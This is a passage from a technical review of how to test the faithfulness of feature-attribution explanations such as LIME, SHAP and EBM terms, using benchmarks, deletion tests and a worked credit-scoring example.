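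The reasoning starts from a way to break any model into one effect for each set of features, which Enouen and Liu write with conditional expectations. If f_S is the effect that belongs to the set S and to no smaller set, the SHAP value of feature i is:

φᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i

This is the same equal split as in the lender's interaction example. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a model's effects only when there are no joint effects. They also describe InstaSHAP, a training method that hides random sets of features while an additive model learns, so that the trained model's terms can be read directly as SHAP values.

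The test must use a model with only one-feature terms. An EBM with pair terms might match a boosted ensemble on the bicycle data, but that would only show that single and pair effects are enough to describe demand. Ordinary SHAP would still merge the joint effect of hour and workday into their separate totals.

Correlated features make the test less reliable for conditional SHAP, but not for marginal SHAP. The lender's model with correlated debt and late payments is purely additive, so it passes perfectly. But taken separately, debt is worth 1.5 and late payments are worth 1.64, which add up to 0.94 more than the 2.2 to be explained. Conditional SHAP treats this overlap as a joint effect of −0.94 and splits it equally between the two features, which is how late payments end up ahead of debt. Enouen and Liu acknowledge this gap and prove that some additive models with correlated features contain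 such joint effects.

Matching accuracy is also weaker evidence than matching predictions. A black box and an additive model can have the same AUROC but compute different functions, because the black box may contain interactions that don't improve its score. A safer test is to train the additive model on the black box's outputs, in log-odds, and measure how much of their variation it reproduces on new cases. If it reproduces nearly all of the variation, the lender can expect marginal SHAP to lose little information on similar cases. The lender also has an additive model that could replace the black box, as Rudin recommended.

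## Testing explanations against a known answer

The most direct test of faithfulness is to run an explainer on a problem whose right answer is known. Researchers can run LIME or SHAP on a glass-box model, such as a logistic regression or an EBM, and compare the output with the model's own terms. They can also generate artificial data from a chosen function, train a model on the data and compare the model's explanations with the function.

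Artificial data works with any kind of model, including neural networks, and lets the researcher choose how strongly the features are correlated. However, a low score could be the fault of either the explainer or the model, as with the simulated loan data of Ragodos and colleagues. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, and argues that it also affects tests that need no known answer, such as changing a feature and watching the prediction, and that only comparisons with a glass-box model avoid it.

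### Measuring agreement

Most studies compare rankings rather than raw numbers, because people usually see the features in order of importance and because different explainers use different scales. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, checks every pair of features to see whether both lists put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in the opposite order and there are n features, then:

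τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − τ) / 2.

In the lender's original model, ranking the applicant's features by the size of their slopes gives debt, income, late payments, while ranking them by the size of their contributions gives debt, late payments, income. Two of the three pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. Spearman's rank correlation, a similar measure based on squared differences in rank, is 0.5.

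Top-k overlap counts the features that appear in the top k of both lists. Here the top two have one feature in common, debt. This is the lowest possible score, because any two pairs chosen from three features share at least one. Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two top-k sets combined, giving 1/3 here. Sign agreement is the share of features for which both lists give the same direction of effect. It is 2/3 here, because the lists disagree about income.

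Small choices can change these scores a lot. If the researcher ranks by signed value instead of absolute value, both lists put debt first, late payments second and income last, and τ rises from 1/3 to 1. Rank measures also use only the order of the contributions, so an explainer that doubled every contribution would still score perfectly. A swap between the two least important features lowers τ as much as a swap at the top, which can lower the score when a table has dozens of features that hardly matter.

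### Explaining a heart-attack model for 442,067 people

The cardiovascular study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues used an EBM as the known answer. The data covered 442,067 respondents to the 2022 round of a US telephone health survey. The models' task was to identify the 5.7% who reported having been diagnosed with a heart attack. With all 39 features, every model reached an AUROC of about 0.89. Two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, often result from the heart disease the models were meant to detect. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05.

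On the remaining 37 features, the EBM was about as accurate as the black boxes (0.8430 against 0.8439 for CatBoost). Someone might well choose to use it, so it is a more realistic test than a toy model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared post-hoc explanations with the EBM's global importances, which are one number per feature for the whole dataset.

| Explainer | Model explained | Samples | Kendall τ with the EBM's importances | Pairs in the opposite order |
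|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | The EBM itself | 25 | 0.724 | 14% |
| KernelSHAP | The EBM itself | 500 | 0.870 | 7% |
| LIME | The EBM itself | Any number tried | About 0.626 | 19% |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 6% |

LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true top ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the strongest features wrong, but two lists of ten with that index share about six features. Two random lists of ten drawn from 37 features would share between two and three on average.

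Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that a post-hoc explanation is an estimate, while a glass-box explanation is exact. The EBM's terms are exact by construction, but the scores don't show how accurate LIME or SHAP is for one person. An explainer that gave every respondent the EBM's global importances would score 1, even though its explanations would be wrong for nearly everyone. The samples are probably respondents whose explanations were averaged, since TreeSHAP needs no random sampling. If so, KernelSHAP's score may have risen from 0.724 to 0.870 only because an average over 500 people varies less than one over 25.

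Low scores are more informative, because if every explanation matched the EBM's terms, the averages would match too. But a mismatch is not necessarily an error. By default, LIME compares the respondent's bin or category with all the others, which is not what an EBM term measures. The EBM also had pair terms, including several that involved sex, and SHAP splits each of these between two features. Even a perfect SHAP calculation could therefore rank the features differently. TreeSHAP came closest to the EBM's importances, even though it was explaining a different model, XGBoost. The two models' predictions were very similar (a correlation of about 0.99), so the choice of model mattered less here than the choice of explainer and the number of samples.

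### LIME and SHAP on linear models

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) scored explanations one case at a time. They used 40 public datasets and three kinds of model whose output is a sum of one term per feature: linear regression, logistic regression, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, they explained the log-odds. The true answer for each feature was its term in the sum, which for a regression is coefficient × value. They compared these terms with the explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output.

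LIME and SHAP did well on linear regression, with average Spearman correlations above 0.7, the level the researchers considered acceptable. They did badly on many of the classification datasets. On an audit dataset, the best explainer averaged only 0.075 for logistic regression and 0.061 for naive Bayes. Within a single dataset, the same explainer could be nearly perfect for some cases and worse than random for others. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust these explanations in high-stakes classification.

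The problem with this conclusion is that, on the log-odds scale, a two-class logistic regression is just as linear as a linear regression. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish the two. If they succeed on one and fail on the other, the cause must be the datasets or the way the test was run.

One likely cause is a difference in reference points. Coefficient × value measures a feature's effect relative to a value of zero, whereas SHAP measures it relative to the background data. The two match if zero is the feature's average, as it is for a standardised number, but not for a category coded as 0 or 1. An earlier version of the study, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, has an example of a logistic regression with two 0-or-1 inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422. When the first input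 is 1 and the second is 0, the "true" scores are 0.422 and 0. But if each input is 1 half the time, SHAP gives 0.211 and −0.211, because a 0 lowers the output compared with the average. Both answers are correct for their own reference points, and the difference may be why scores for the two classifiers fell as the number of categorical features rose.

The choice of units has a similar effect. Suppose the lender rescales each feature to run from 0 (three standard deviations below average) to 1 (three above) and adjusts the coefficients so that every prediction stays the same. The applicant's SHAP values are still 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. Coefficient × value is now 3.6 for debt, 2.5 for late payments and −1.5 for income, so the sign for income flips. For a borrower who is average on every feature, the SHAP values are all zero, but the "true" scores are 2.4, 1.5 and −1.8.

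The 2021 version, which used 20 datasets, shows how much this can matter. With standardised features, LIME scored higher than SHAP on logistic regression (0.497 against 0.396). When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, SHAP scored higher than LIME (0.397 against 0.150), although the models' accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the explainers make hidden assumptions about how the features are distributed. But rescaling alone shouldn't change SHAP values or default LIME coefficients, because both compare the case with other cases rather than with zero. Refitting the models may have changed the explanations slightly, but much of the shift probably came from the "true" scores.

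The reference point can't explain all the scores. LPI had the highest average in the 2021 version, 0.55 on logistic regression, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. In an additive model, the average change that LPI measures is exactly the feature's contribution with the sign reversed. LPI and marginal SHAP should therefore rank features by size in the same order and get the same score, yet SHAP averaged only 0.396. On a diabetes dataset with only standardised numerical features, both should have scored almost 1, but LPI scored 0.593 and SHAP 0.856. The way the explanations were computed or compared seems to have lowered the scores, so they are weak evidence against the methods. The top methods also changed in the 2023 version, where LIME had the highest average for logistic regression and SHAP for naive Bayes.

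### How XAI-Bench computes true Shapley values

XAI-Bench is a set of artificial datasets with software for scoring explainers. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues describe it in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). Conditional SHAP requires knowing how every set of features predicts the rest, and they built XAI-Bench because real datasets rarely have enough cases to show this. With artificial data, researchers can calculate it from the known distribution.

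In the simplest version, the features follow a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. A label function then turns the features into outcomes. It can be linear, curved but additive, a sum of step functions, or linear with different weights in different regions. The researcher trains a model on the results and explains its predictions. If the features in group 2 are known and those in group 1 are absent, the expected values of the absent ones are:

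μ* = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' averages, Σ₂₂ contains the variances and covariances of the known features, and Σ₁₂ contains the covariances between the two groups. For the lender's borrowers with a correlation of 0.4, a debt of 1.5 gives expected late payments of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the value used earlier for conditional SHAP. A similar formula gives the remaining spread around the expected values. The software draws absent values from this distribution, runs the model on them, averages the outputs, and computes the Shapley values from those averages.

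The score, called GT-Shapley, is the Pearson correlation between an explainer's numbers and these true values. It largely avoids the blame problem because the true values come from the trained model rather than from the label function, and even a badly trained network has correct Shapley values. XAI-Bench also has four scores based on changing or removing features.

Liu and colleagues also made artificial copies of real datasets. For a wine-quality dataset, they measured the correlations among its 11 features, drew new wines from a normal distribution with the same correlations, and labelled each new wine according to the most similar real ones. The table gives GT-Shapley scores for one fully artificial dataset and two such copies.

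| Explainer | Neural network, artificial data with ρ = 0.5 | Decision tree, simulated wine data | Decision tree, simulated forest-fire data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | Not reported |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP designed for correlated features. MAPLE fits a linear model near the case being explained, using a random forest to decide which training cases count as near. SHAPR's lead is unsurprising, because it estimates the same conditional Shapley values that the test uses as the truth. Liu and colleagues also provide a marginal option, which should favour ordinary SHAP.

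The benchmark also has practical limits. True Shapley values soon become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data almost certainly differs from real data. Kadra and colleagues have since used XAI-Bench to score instance-weight networks.

### Does correlation make explanations worse?

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five post-hoc methods on XAI-Bench, where the answers are known, and found that correlation among the features affected the scores more than the choice of method did. MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Scores fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. They also warn that a comparison has to be repeated with several random seeds to be reliable.

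In the 2023 study of linear models by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, by contrast, LIME and SHAP tended to score higher on the classifiers when the real datasets had more pairs of strongly correlated features. The datasets differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that correlation helps. Both results can still be right, because correlation matters much more for some definitions of the truth than for others.

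In the lender's additive model, when debt and late payments have a correlation of 0.4, marginal SHAP still matches the model's terms, with a τ of 1, but the conditional Shapley values rank late payments above debt. Measured against the conditional values, marginal SHAP's τ falls from 1 to 1/3, although its output is unchanged. A drop in score under correlation may therefore mean that the reference values changed, not that the explainer got worse.

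### Choosing the true attribution

The table below extends this comparison to four explainers and three definitions of the truth, using the lender's additive model with correlated debt and late payments. It assumes every explainer does its calculation perfectly and ranks the features by the size of their scores.

| Explainer | τ if the truth is slopes | τ if the truth is contributions | τ if the truth is conditional Shapley values |
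|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal LIME | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Conditional SHAP | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| LIME with quartile bins | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Explainers score perfectly when tested against the definition they use and lower when tested against another, although none of them is wrong. With only three features, swapping one pair changes τ by 2/3, so these differences look larger than they would in a table with 30 features.

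Published benchmarks differ in this way. *OpenXAI* (2022) provides six attribution methods and eleven measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. When it compares explanations with a logistic regression, it uses the coefficients as the truth, so every case has the same right answer. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues report that SmoothGrad came closer to this truth than LIME or SHAP did. SmoothGrad had an advantage because it averages slopes, and coefficients are slopes. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also object that coefficients describe the whole model and can't be the truth about one case. That is right for contributions, but a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so the coefficients are the correct answer for someone who wants slopes.

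In the 2021 version, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defended their choice by saying that coefficient × value is the only breakdown the model uses. A program would compute that breakdown, but other coefficients and another constant can give the same predictions, as the rescaled loan model showed. The EBM has less of this problem because its software centres each term to average zero over the training data, so its terms use nearly the same reference point as marginal SHAP. Pair terms still leave some choice in the breakdown.

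*EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, takes its ground truth from the data instead of the model. It criticizes common faithfulness measures because they can give high scores to explanations that assign large credit to suppressors. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose a borrower's recorded debt is the true debt plus a random error, and a second column holds the error. The best model subtracts the second column from the first. The error is unrelated to default, so *EXACT* would count any credit it gets as a false positive. But the model uses the error, so a faithful explanation has to give it credit. The disagreement over marginal and conditional SHAP is the same.

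A researcher should therefore decide what the explanation is for, choose the known answer that fits that purpose, and convert every explainer's output to the same quantity before scoring it. Ragodos and colleagues converted SHAP values to slopes by dividing each value by the feature's distance from its mean. This fails when the feature equals its mean, because both numbers are then zero. For curved models, it gives the average slope between the mean and the case, not the slope at the case.

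### Do the results carry over to black boxes?

Logistic regression can be explained without LIME or SHAP, so these tests are useful only if they reveal something about more complex models. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues treat them as a sanity check. An explainer that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one, though passing doesn't guarantee success. This rule is sensible when the failure comes from poor estimation, such as when KernelSHAP uses too few samples. It doesn't hold when the explainer fails only because the test defines the correct answer differently from the explainer. For example, SHAP's score of 1/3 against the slopes of the loan model is no reason to expect it to misstate the contributions in a boosted ensemble.

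Good scores carry over less well because additive models have no interactions between features, which are the hardest part to explain. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared four ways of summarising a whole black box as a sum of one-feature effects, including one based on Shapley values and one based on gradients. They showed that the methods represent interactions differently. In the lender's model, SHAP splits the interaction term, while the slopes count it twice. A test on a purely additive model can't show how an explainer handles interactions.

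The shape of the model's function also affects how well an explanation method performs. An ideal version of LIME would score perfectly on a logistic regression but have trouble with the step functions of tree ensembles, so a test on logistic regression alone would miss the problem.

XAI-Bench comes closer to testing explanations of a black box because its true Shapley values can be computed for a neural network. But its published label functions are mostly additive, so a network trained on them is unlikely to learn strong interactions. A better test would use a glass-box model or an artificial function with interactions of known size, and strengthen them until they matched those in the black box. The researcher could estimate the strength of the black box's interactions by fitting additive models with and without pair terms to its outputs and measuring how much the pair terms improve the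 fit.

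## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs

For most black-box models, there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can still change a case's feature values, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. If debt is the main reason for an applicant's high score, replacing the debt figure with a typical one should lower the score a lot. These tests differ in how they change the features and in whether they use the explanation's ranking of the features or the values it assigns to them. Which explanations score well depends largely on these choices.

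### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces a case's features with reference values one at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. The output should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from the reference case and puts in the applicant's values, again with the top-ranked feature first, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests became popular for image classifiers, where the features are pixels. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted them to tables. They score an order of n features by adding up the outputs along the way:

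AUC = f(x⁽⁰⁾) + f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the starting case and x⁽ʲ⁾ is the case after j replacements. AUC here means the area under this curve, not AUROC. A good replacement order gives a low AUC in a deletion test and a high AUC in an insertion test.

In the lender's original model, replacing the applicant's features with the average gives these log-odds:

| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three | AUC |
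|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution (debt, late payments, income) | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| By size of slope (debt, income, late payments) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six possible orders | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Contributions score better than slopes on a deletion test, although both are equally correct. In an additive model, replacing a feature with its average removes exactly that feature's contribution, so no order scores better than the order of the contributions. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value is optimal for every additive model and for any increasing function of one, such as the probabilities from a logistic regression. The design of the deletion test therefore favours SHAP on these models.

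This link can fail when features interact. In an example adapted from Hama and colleagues, three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when inserted alone, but the first two overlap, so together they add 1.5 less than their sum. SHAP splits the overlap equally between those two and assigns the three features values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order takes the output from 0 to 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, a better curve because the output rises sooner. SHAP's order can be worse because SHAP averages each feature's effect over all insertion orders, while the curve uses only one.

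The sign of an attribution also affects the result of a deletion test. Hama and colleagues sort features by signed value, so features that lower the output come last. If a researcher sorts by absolute size instead, a strongly protective feature may come first, and deleting it raises the predicted risk, so a correct explanation scores poorly.

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on Bangalore house prices, using neural networks, and on electron collisions. KernelSHAP did best overall. Integrated gradients did nearly as well and was much faster. It averages the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the actual case and multiplies them by the distance. Both methods estimate contributions, so these results are roughly what one would expect from a test that favors such estimates.

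### Other tests without a known answer

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the output changes when the top k features change a little. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) changes all the others instead. *OpenXAI* uses the same formula for both:

PGI or PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ]

For PGI, x′ is the case with small random noise added to the top k features, and for PGU it is the case with noise added to the remaining features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. In a linear model, the effect of the noise depends only on the slopes, so these tests favour explanations that report slopes, just as deletion favours those that report contributions.

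Faithfulness correlation uses the explanation's numbers as well as their order. It picks random sets S of a fixed size, replaces the features in each set with reference values, and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the attributions:

corr over S [ f(x) − f(x with S replaced), Σ φⱼ for j in S ]

Pearson correlation does not change under a constant shift or a change of scale. In the credit example, replacing one feature at a time lowers the log-odds by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The slopes 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 correlate with these falls at over 0.999, even though the slope for income has the opposite sign. With absolute slopes, the correlation is 0.39.

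Monotonicity checks whether the effects shrink as one goes down the ranking. Definitions vary, but one version inserts the features in order of importance and counts how often a step changes the output at least as much as the next step does:

M = (number of steps with |change| ≥ |next change|) / (n − 1)

Infidelity treats the attribution as a prediction. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the case and measures the squared gap between the change that the attribution implies and the actual change:

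INFD = E[ ( Σ φⱼIⱼ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Lower scores are better, and in a linear model the slopes score zero. A researcher can also describe each perturbation only by which features it switches off, using 1 for off and 0 for on. The contributions then score zero instead of the slopes, so readers can't tell from the measure's name which of the two it tests.

The next table shows the results of these tests on the lender's original model. PGI and PGU use k = 2, and the noise for PGI, PGU and infidelity has a standard deviation of 0.1.

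| Test | Better score | Contributions | Slopes | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC | Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Insertion AUC | High | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Monotonicity | High | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PGI | High | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| PGU | Low | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Infidelity | Low | 0.012 | 0 | Depends on the numbers |

ROAR (remove and retrain) changes the model as well as the inputs. It removes the top-ranked features from every row of the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy:

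loss(t) = accuracy of the original model − accuracy after removing the top t features and retraining

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) removes the fraction t of features that an explanation ranks as most important, retrains the model, and measures how much accuracy falls. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall a lot even when t is small. Retraining lets the model adapt to the missing values, so the result no longer depends on how the original model handles inputs unlike its training data. But ROAR takes a lot of compute, because new models have to be trained for each explanation method and each value of t.

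### How these tests go wrong

Like marginal SHAP, replacing features one at a time can create impossible cases. If a lender's table contains both the number of late payments and the days since the last one, replacing the first with zero creates a borrower who was never late but was late 20 days ago. A jump in the model's output for such a borrower is weak evidence about the real applicant. Two warning signs are that the output also jumps when features are deleted in a random order, and that a classifier trained to tell the altered rows from real ones does so easily. Hama and colleagues reduced the problem in their house-price test by taking the replacement values from a real, fairly similar house. From the 20 closest houses that differed in at least 12 features, they chose the one whose predicted price differed most.

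The small noise in PGI makes impossible cases less likely, but PGI can fail in a different way on tree ensembles. If the noise is too small to move any feature across a split, the model's output doesn't change and every explanation scores zero.

When features are correlated, the result of a deletion test can depend on how the removed value is replaced. In the lender's additive model, with a correlation of 0.4 between debt and late payments, a test could replace a missing value with its expected value given the remaining features. Removing debt then lowers the log-odds from 1.5 only to 0.94, because two late payments suggest above-average debt. Removing late payments lowers them to 0.80. The best deletion order now starts with late payments, as in conditional SHAP, although the model and the applicant are the same. A researcher can detect this by running the test with both kinds of replacement.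 If the top-scoring explanation method changes, the result depends on the choice of replacement as much as on the quality of the explanations.

The replacement value matters even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical approved borrower, who has debt of 0.5, no unusual late payments (0) and income of 1. The contributions are now 0.8 for debt, 1.0 for late payments and 0.9 for income, so debt falls from first place to last. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which, for the same model and input, integrated gradients gave most features contributions of opposite sign when the baseline was zero and when it was an average. They argue that this is correct behaviour, and a fault only if researchers don't report their baseline or if they present the result as the only right one. That seems right, but an explanation and its test should then use the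 same baseline, because otherwise a low score may only reflect the mismatch.

Because ROAR retrains the model, it can test the data instead of the original model. Suppose the lender's model relies mainly on debt and ignores a second column that nearly duplicates it. An explanation that ranks debt first is right. But when ROAR removes debt, the new model learns to use the duplicate and stays just as accurate, so debt looks unimportant. Deleting the same features without retraining can reveal this problem. If the original model gets much worse and the retrained one doesn't, the information was available elsewhere in the table.

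Retraining can also mislead because the pattern of removed values can reveal the label. ROAR removes different features from different rows, depending on each row's explanation. If late payments are the top-ranked feature mainly for risky borrowers, most rows missing that value will belong to risky borrowers. The retrained model can learn this pattern and stay accurate, which makes a good explanation look poor.

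### When the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Besides infidelity, they consider two measures for explanations that only name a set R of important features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

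A high comprehensiveness score means the prediction depended on the features named in the explanation, and a low sufficiency score means those features are enough to support it.

For example, suppose a model starts at a default probability of 0.05, adds 0.85 if debt or late payments are high, and adds another 0.05 if income is low. An applicant with all three problems gets 0.95. An explanation that names only debt has a sufficiency score of 0.05, where lower is better, because high debt alone keeps the probability at 0.90. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because the late payments still add the 0.85 when debt is removed. An explanation that names only income has a comprehensiveness of 0.05, where higher is better, and a sufficiency score of 0.85. Debt is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness.

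Shanklin and colleagues don't think researchers should look for one correct measure of faithfulness. In their view, a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of numbers or features can be interpreted as different claims: that the prediction depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the numbers can be used to predict what happens when the features change. Researchers have to decide which claim is meant, based on the explanation's purpose, before choosing a test.

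Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. It has to give the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, computing each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved borrower, and naming the largest few. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this picks the notice with the highest score on a weighted form of faithfulness correlation. This makes the procedure faithful by that measure, but doesn't show that the measure suits a refusal notice. The official interpretation of the rules mentions comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. As the credit example shows, the choice of comparison group can change the first reason on the notice.

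### *OpenXAI* and the need for a random control

Scores on these tests are hard to interpret without a comparison. A PGI of 0.045 could be good or bad, depending on the model, the noise and the number of features. A random control provides a comparison by assigning each feature a random attribution and running the same test. An explanation that scores only slightly better than the control provides almost no information about the quantity being tested.

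In 2022, *OpenXAI* included this control in its tests using up to 1,000 test cases per dataset on logistic regressions and neural networks. The next table gives its results for logistic regressions on home-equity credit lines and census income.

| Explanation | PGI, credit lines | PGU, credit lines | PGI, census income | PGU, census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
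| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |

Across all datasets and models, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on PGI. SHAP did very poorly on the credit data, and the contributions for the lender's model likewise scored only slightly better than a random order on PGI. Small noise tests a model's slopes, which SHAP doesn't estimate. The results are therefore good evidence that LIME, as *OpenXAI* ran it, recovered the slopes of these models, but they give little reason to think that SHAP misdescribed the models. Integrated gradients matched the plain gradients exactly on both datasets, which suggests that the benchmark left out the usual multiplication by the distance from the reference case.

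Researchers also have to run the random orders to find the random score, because it can be hard to predict. In an additive model, deleting features in a random order gives, on average, a straight line from the applicant's score to the reference score, but Hama and colleagues show that interactions move this average away from the line. Random attributions can do surprisingly well on some measures, and in at least one published comparison they scored best on monotonicity.

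### LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues ran a larger benchmark, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 classification datasets. They explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. For each dataset they picked up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong.

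Pereira and colleagues used two faithfulness measures. Faithfulness Estimate measures how closely changes in the prediction follow the attributions when features are changed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Selectivity is a deletion test, so lower is better. They also measured sensitivity, or how much the explanation changes when the inputs change slightly, using 20 altered copies of each case. The table gives the range of average scores across ten groups of models, sorted by predictive performance, for the cases that all models got right. They reported Faithfulness Estimate with its sign reversed, and the table uses the original sign.

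| Measure | Better score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | High | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Feature ablation's near-perfect faithfulness score is mostly circular, as Pereira and colleagues recognise, because the method and the test change the inputs in similar ways. In the example where either high debt or late payments add 0.85 to the probability, feature ablation would give both features a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other to add the same 0.85. This explanation would get a perfect score on a test that also removes one feature at a time, even though it leaves out almost everything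 that produced the prediction.

Selectivity is a fairer comparison because it removes features cumulatively, and the three methods scored almost the same on it. In the group with the largest gap, KernelSHAP averaged 0.571 and feature ablation 0.530. The benchmark had no random control, so we can't tell from these scores whether the three methods ranked the features well or did little better than chance. Random attributions should average about zero on Faithfulness Estimate, so LIME's scores were close to random in several groups.

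LIME's settings probably explain much of its result. Pereira and colleagues used 200 artificial cases per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1. The datasets had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776. With so many features, almost every artificial case may be too far from the case being explained to get much weight. The slopes of the two tree-based models are also zero nearly everywhere, while the test measures something closer to contributions. Pereira and colleagues limit their negative conclusion about LIME to the kernel settings they tested.

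The same settings may be why LIME was the most stable method overall, since an explanation that hardly responds to the model will also hardly respond to small input changes. KernelSHAP had the highest average sensitivity, but it too used only 200 samples, so some of the variation may be random error between runs. Feature ablation was usually steady but had the worst extremes, including one dataset-level score of 72.6 among the cases that all models got wrong. In the best-performing group, LIME's average sensitivity (0.374) was higher than its maximum (0.344), which can't happen if both come from the same altered copies.

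Pereira and colleagues conclude that the quality of explanations depends more on how complex the dataset is than on how well the model predicts. Their evidence that complexity matters is thin. The strongest correlation they report, 0.71, is between the number of features and a measure of how widely attributions are spread across them. That measure can reach higher values when there are more features, so some correlation is almost inevitable. For faithfulness and average sensitivity, the correlations were weak to moderate.

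### What an attribution can't reveal

People often read a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such readings can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
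- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function, its own value and its own background values.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case's value and that some of the background data lie outside the range of changes in question. Finally, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as moderately sized neural networks are.

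Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the risk rises with debt near this applicant or that it falls. Sensitivity here means the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity means the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Both take the worst case over all models that fit the description. The theorem states that:

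sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

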